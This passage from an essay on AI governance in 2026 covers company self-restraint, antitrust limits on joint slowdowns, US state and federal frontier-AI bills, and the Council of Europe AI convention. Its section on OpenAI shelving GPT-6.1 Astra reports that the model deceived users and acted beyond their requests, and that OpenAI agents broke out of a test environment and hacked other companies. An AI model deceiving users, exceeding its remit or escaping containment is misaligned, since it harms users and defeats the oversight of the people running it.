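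Reputation helps enforce safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but his account is plausible for practices that recruits can see and companies can easily copy, such as publishing a framework. It is less plausible for delaying a company's best product by six months.

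Staff can also resign and explain why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His departure caused a lot of bad publicity, but OpenAI disbanded the team and did not restore it.

Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier order about its privacy promises. A developer that advertised safety tests and secretly skipped them could face a similar case. A developer that openly rewrites its safety framework before releasing a model faces much less legal risk, because it has not deceived anyone. This encourages companies to make vague promises and to withdraw them publicly. Some newer laws go further by requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework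 and follow it.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back. Three weeks earlier, the writer Robin Sloan had quoted Pachocki in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars.

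This is the best evidence so far that a company will hold back a model by itself, with no regulator ordering it to. But it was a fairly easy case:

- OpenAI already had strong new models on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.
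- Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's own customers, who do not want an agent that deceives them. OpenAI had also admitted in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

A model that pleases its users but helps a few of them build weapons would be a harder test of a company's safety commitments, because the model would sell well and the people harmed would not be its customers. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

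### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States that may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

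| What the companies agree | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| To tell each other about new ways of tricking models into dangerous answers | Low, since nobody competes any less |
| To run the same dangerous-capability tests, with each company deciding when to release | Moderate; defensible under the rule of reason |
| That nobody will release a more capable model before next June | High; this is a joint limit on what customers can buy |

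Regulators have reason to distrust agreements among rivals to innovate more slowly, since two such agreements between carmakers left the public with dirtier air. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete on technology to reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust.

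Good motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they defended a joint delay by saying that racing is dangerous.

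### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani 2026) describes their case. They allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him.

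The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, ten days later, was therefore the kind of restraint they accept. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Both sides take the danger seriously but disagree about which venue should deal with it.

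The suit looks weak on the public facts. Plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by rivals do not necessarily amount to one. None of the four companies announced a common schedule or a limit on training. Still, public signals between competitors can help prove a secret deal, and a successful plaintiff recovers triple damages, which is enough to make a company's lawyers nervous about safety meetings.

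### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult, and that the government should at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both can be right, because companies can work on shared tests and audits now, while an agreement to limit the speed of AI development needs legal protection.

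Washington has shown little interest in granting AI companies an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By September, however, Senator Josh Hawley was saying that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the large AI companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

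The critics have a point, because a slowdown agreed among today's leading companies would tend to preserve their lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether joint safety slowdowns need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and suggested that the Justice Department answer companies' questions with "business review letters", which state whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another cited the engineers' case, warned against letting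 agencies trade competition for safety at all, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third wanted regulation before release instead, saying that developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

Antitrust guidance would help less than the experts' answers imply. A business review letter describes only the Justice Department's intentions, so subscribers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Justice Department has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, which would keep a waiver narrow. But the administration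 would have to want a slowdown, and Trump has rejected calls for one. His accord commits the signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, but a president's encouragement does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

### The protection that standards bodies have

One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards organisation as a way to cooperate within existing law. A 2004 statute requires courts to judge such a body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its activities, it also pays only actual damages, instead of triple, if it loses an antitrust suit.

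The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part, so Google could still owe triple damages for what it agreed at a meeting. It also applies only if the organisation is open and balanced, with due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to qualify because all its members are frontier developers.

Companies can pack the vote even in an open body. In the early 1980s, steel companies feared that a US fire-safety association would approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law, although they had broken none of the association's rules.

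A standards body could host an agreement on how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, provided that small developers, customers and independent researchers had real influence over it. It would be a poor venue for agreeing on how long all developers should wait before releasing such a model. Companies that want a binding delay need a legislature to impose it, or at least to permit it.

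## Legislatures: the EU, the US states and Congress

A statute binds companies that never agreed to it. The EU's AI Act applies to Meta's models even though the company refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote at the time that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

A legislature can also make companies hand over information, which is especially useful for AI because developers hold most of the evidence about their models. It can let a regulator fine a company or stop a product. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, bringing it back after making changes.

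ChatGPT stayed online everywhere else, because the regulator's power ended at the border. The AI Act likewise applies mainly once a company puts a model on the EU market, so it does little to regulate a model that an American lab uses only internally. Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, since AI companies pay far more.

Legislatures can act quickly. California passed and signed SB 53, its law on frontier models, in under nine months, a quarter of the time ISO now allows for a standard. But a later majority can weaken what an earlier one passed, as happened when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. In a federal country, the national legislature can also override the states.

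### Three laws on frontier models

The EU, California and New York all identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the two states use 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and the states' in under 12 days.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
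|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure models against theft, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report incidents | Similar, plus registering with the state |
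| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Regulator | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general; the emergency services office receives reports | State attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator |
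| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and it can also apply the stricter rules to a model that falls below it if the model is dangerous enough.

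The code of practice fills in the EU's duties, and its safety chapter borrows heavily from the companies' own frameworks. A developer that signs it agrees to:

1. write a framework and set levels of risk that it will not accept
2. examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people
3. bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified
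4. send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Because the code is divided into chapters, xAI could accept the safety chapter and reject the rest, including the copyright chapter. The IETF's opt-out group had put everything into one document, so it could not get agreement on just part of it.

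Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that has not signed the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act.

New York ended up with a weaker law than its legislature first passed. The June 2025 version forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, with fines of up to $30 million. AI companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators replace most of it with text close to California's SB 53, which they did in early 2026. SB 53 had itself replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed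 in 2024 before signing SB 53. Both stricter bills had passed the legislature, so opponents only had to persuade the governor in each state.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses national and international standards in its framework, but it does not say which ones. It also lets the developer choose its own thresholds. The developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a significant change, publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes a voluntary framework enforceable without making it stricter. OpenAI's clause about relaxing safeguards when a rival releases a risky model would be lawful in California, because the clause is in its published framework.

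In the first public dispute under SB 53, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as consumer law does.

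The penalties also differ far more than the duties do. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month before it finishes the tests it promised. In California one violation would cost it at most $1 million, so even certain detection would not deter it unless the state could prove dozens of violations. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a 10% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $60 million, more than the gain. No such fine appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the AI Office got its enforcement powers.

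### From a moratorium to a federal bill

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states into the same moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, concluded that both versions would have blocked frontier safety laws like the RAISE Act but also reached much further, for example to laws protecting children online (ARI, 2025). A paper from the Senate Commerce Committee warned that states could not even have enforced rules on their own use of AI.

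State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also opposed it and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

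President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so in his order of 11 December 2025 he told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws.

The lawsuits have had to rely on the Constitution, because there is no federal AI statute for state laws to conflict with. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Colorado's legislators replaced the law the next month. xAI also challenged a California law that makes developers disclose what data they trained on, but in March a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. Neither case was about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

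The administration also kept asking Congress for a statute. Its March 2026 framework called for limits on state laws and no new federal regulator. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the framework as a non-binding wish list, and notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn had just published a 291-page draft of her own. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on frontier developers for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three frontier laws that the draft could displace. Illinois legislators had just passed the newest of the three, SB 315, which adds independent audits (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*).

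*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft, leaked in September, would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July. It has three tiers of duties, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones above it in this table:

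| Developer | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

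A lab that had spent $9 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because a developer has to meet both the spending and sales thresholds to move up. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so unlike the EU it could not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The developer in the earlier example would risk $30 million for its month of violation, far more than in California but less than the $50 million it would gain.

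The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model at once for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding that it poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The developer would normally get a warning first, and could ask for a hearing at which the department would have to justify the order. The secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day final order. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

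No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit responds to a 2026 episode described in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic shut out all users to be sure of complying. The US government can therefore already take a frontier model off the market, but under rules written for other purposes.

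In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law.

The bill favours the companies more than its sponsors' description suggests, in two ways. It sets no end date for pre-emption, whereas the June draft would have suspended state laws for three years. It also sets no start date, although the federal duty to publish and follow a framework begins up to a year after enactment. California's version of that duty could therefore lapse well before the federal one replaces it. The bill does not define "new" duties, so a state could argue that its existing law survives, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, expects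 the bill to displace the California, New York and Illinois laws.

### Licensing private verifiers

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Governments would set the goals and license private firms to check that companies meet them. These firms could pay staff more than a government agency can and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

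The June draft gave the job of licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, with $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. The July bill gives it to a new under secretary of commerce. The process would run like this:

1. A would-be verifier submits its tests and methods, along with proof that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The under secretary licenses it if the plan is adequate.
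3. A very large developer hires the verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. At least every six months the verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time, and recommends fixes. The company has 14 days to respond.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that could permit models with a high chance of disaster. On a crude calculation, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster passes if the chance of disaster is below 2%. If the benefits were $200 billion, it would pass at any chance below 20%. The bill does not require the verifier to be more cautious than this, though a sensible one would be.

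The most familiar objection is that the developer chooses its verifier. In Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, a company avoids the most lenient certifier because users would not trust its approval. Here the law requires the check whether or not customers care about it, so a developer has more reason to look for the most lenient licensed verifier.

Certification paid for by the manufacturer has failed in Europe. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone, while a German certifier licensed under EU rules approved its quality system for years. PIP paid the certifier, which checked its paperwork and procedures but did not test the implants.

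To deter lenient verifiers, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has checked turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the threat works only if other verifiers can take over, and few people outside the large AI companies have the skills. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits, because a victim could sue only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Immunity may attract firms that could never insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it removes one of their main reasons to be careful.

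Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if the department licensed nobody. The Commission's plan to postpone the EU's high-risk duties similarly delayed them until standards were ready, but it set final dates by which they would begin anyway.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated the bill's origin as unverified because its 37 pages never mention the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then publicly confirmed its origin. The draft was unfinished, with penalty amounts still blank.

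| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, at least every six months | Evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department, every 180 days |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal court, after the department makes its case |
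| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Displaced | Displaced; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic's proposed bill would let a court act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

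Safety advocates reacted angrily. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least burdensome and cheapest audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

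Cimino's reply, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length, gave ground on some points:

- **Pre-emption:** the wording was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc reports, and Anthropic would revise it. States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that labs can shut a model down.
- **Blocking:** a power this large needs a court to guard against abuse, though the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.
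- **Thresholds:** the draft took them from California law, and it was probably time to look at them again.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, rejected the argument about courts. Cimino had compared the power to emergency workplace safety rules. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a frontier model could do irreversible harm, so the government has to be able to stop it first and argue later.

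The critics are right about the evaluators. According to Cimino, Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and a system of self-certified evaluators does not meet that condition. But the draft has strengths, including its lower computing threshold and provisions on security and automated AI research that Hashim considers better than the FRONTIER Act's.

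Anthropic has a better case on the courts. It had recently lost access to its customers through a hasty government order, so it has a selfish reason to want a judge involved, but other developers could face the same thing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary with a grudge could shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days, and during that time courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. An order that takes effect at once but goes before a judge within days would let the government act quickly while limiting abuse.

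### One rulebook or fifty

The case for a single federal law is strongest for rules on how developers train models. An article in Lawfare argues that labs do not train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training change the product nationwide. Californians would then be making policy for Texans, who cannot vote in California. Complying with different audits and reporting deadlines would also cost a small developer more, relative to its size, than a large one. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

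State laws on frontier safety, though, do not differ much yet. New York copied most of California's text, and both laws exempt small companies from their main duties. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the June draft's key definitions largely matched the states' as well. States differ much more on hiring software, chatbots for children and privacy, which the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves to them. The bill would therefore save companies little under existing laws. It would help them more by protecting them from stricter future laws, such as a rule requiring developers to be able to shut down a model. Newsom had set a November 2026 deadline for a study of that idea.

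The opposing argument is that states act when Congress does not. Every US law that specifically regulates frontier models came from a state, and Illinois added audits only after California and New York had shown that a disclosure law could pass. A weak federal law would end those experiments, and Congress might not return to the subject for years. This argument is decisive against the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with nothing, but weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose reporting deadlines, fines and emergency orders are all tougher than California's.

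AI companies and investors have backed opposing political groups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million that campaigns for one national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, although Anthropic's own draft would also have overridden state laws. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that follow the EU's code as complying with California's rules. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports, and only for federal rules that the state accepts as strict enough.

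Republicans also disagree among themselves, which makes it harder to pass a bill with their votes alone. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

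## Treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

A federal AI law would bind developers in the United States but not those in China. Governments that want the same rule in more than one country can pass matching laws, which any of them could later repeal, or they can sign a treaty promising each other to keep those laws.

### How a treaty gets its force

A treaty goes through several stages before it changes anything for a company or an official:

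1. The negotiating states adopt a text, which binds nobody yet.
2. A government signs to show that it intends to join. After that it should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out the terms.
3. The state ratifies, which means that it formally consents to be bound. Most governments need their parliament's approval first, and a US president needs two-thirds of the Senate.
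4. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and binds only those states.
5. Each state gives the treaty effect at home. Dutch courts can apply a clear treaty rule directly, while British courts generally have to wait for Parliament to pass an Act.

A state can stop at any of these stages, and most treaties let a party leave after giving notice. Reluctant states can use this freedom to weaken a text, because negotiators who want many signatures cut whatever those states dislike. The Council of Europe's AI convention lost much of its content this way. In a forum that decides by consensus, a reluctant state can also block the text, as Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

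### What the Council of Europe's convention asks

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that looks after Europe's main human rights treaties. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party has to:

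- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, including privacy and equality
- protect elections, courts and public debate from AI that undermines them
- let people whose rights an AI system significantly affects get enough information to contest a decision, and complain to an authority
- seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine
- assess and reduce risks, with tests before first use where appropriate
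- give an independent body the powers and money to oversee all this

Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state with good laws may have to change little.

If a woman loses her benefits because of a welfare office's fraud-detection software, her government must make sure she can learn enough about the software's role to challenge the decision. If a private bank uses similar software to refuse her a loan, her protection depends on a choice her government has made.

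The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party only has to "address" the risks, and it must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart, partly because the official commentary accepts voluntary measures. A government could therefore rely on company promises like those from the Seoul summit.

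There are three further gaps:

- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is entirely outside it.
- So is research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. That leaves out most of what a frontier lab does with a model before release.

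No court enforces the convention and nobody can fine a party that ignores it. Parties report on their progress within two years and then periodically, and settle disputes by negotiation. Stoyanova points out that the convention could be enforced less directly through the European Court of Human Rights, which regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights and can rule against a government.

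### How companies dropped out of the text

The first drafts covered companies on the same terms as governments. Stoyanova traces how this changed:

| Text | Private companies | Rights of people affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered directly | Specific rights, such as human review of a decision |
| July 2023 | Direct coverage gone | Most specific rights gone |
| December 2023 | Three rival options | Duties on states, many still disputed |
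| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how to deal with them | Duties on states |

Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, interviewed people who knew the negotiations. According to his *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. American officials did not want to get ahead of Congress, which had not passed an AI law, so they argued that the treaty should cover only governments' own use of AI. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them.

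By early 2024 the talks were stuck on whether the treaty should cover private companies. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. They wanted companies covered only if their government opted them in, while the EU wanted companies covered unless their government opted them out. The final text requires every party to make a declaration about companies, but a government can declare the weaker option.

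The EU could accept this compromise because its AI Act would cover companies in Europe anyway. Germany, France and several other EU governments had said that wide participation mattered more to them than an ambitious text. The compromise mostly affected people in countries without such a law, and they had few advocates in the negotiations. In January 2023 the negotiators decided to draft without campaign groups present. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cited anonymous sources who suspected American pressure.

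The positions of individual states remain secret, as the committee's secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in 2025. Any account of what each state wanted has to rely on leaks and interviews, so it is hard to give one with confidence.

Other clauses also became weaker. In the December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023), three of the four options for the national security exemption limited it to "essential" interests, a word missing from the final text. A bracketed clause, which negotiators had not yet agreed on, would have required parties to set up ways to ban uses of AI incompatible with human rights. The final text only requires them to assess whether a ban is needed. It also omits a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers.

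In a unanimously adopted opinion, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to companies in full when they ratify it.

### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. The EU made that ratification on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

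The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it would enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last one came on 15 December 2026, for example, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

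Several websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* saying that the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others. The official list shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and that France has done neither.

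No EU country has signed separately from the EU, so the three member states will probably come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

So far, weakening the convention to attract more countries has gone badly. The concessions helped win signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but more than two years after the signing ceremony, none of them has ratified it. The current US administration has campaigned against AI regulation at home, so it is unlikely to ask the Senate for approval. The EU is the only party that has ratified, and its residents gain little new protection. It declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, and the main high-risk duties under that law do not start until December 2027.

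Hoxtell thinks the general wording makes the convention more adaptable and easier for distant countries to accept. That could still prove right if, say, Japan ratifies. But a state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite that state.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The convention leaves out defence, so governments have discussed weapons elsewhere. An autonomous weapon can find, select and attack a target without a human intervening. An example could be a drone that hunts by itself for tanks or, more controversially, for people.

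The main venue for the autonomous weapons talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. The treaty so far has five protocols, which cover particular weapons. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined it. So the forum can ban a weapon in advance if the big military powers are willing to do without it.

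The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any state can block a decision by objecting. This is much stricter than the IETF's rough consensus, because the president of a CCW conference cannot set aside an objection that the other states have already answered.

Each stage of the talks has had a mandate, a sentence that sets out what the diplomats may do:

| Agreed in | What the parties agreed to do |
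|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold informal expert meetings to discuss questions about these weapons |
| 2016 | Set up a formal group of governmental experts, open to all parties |
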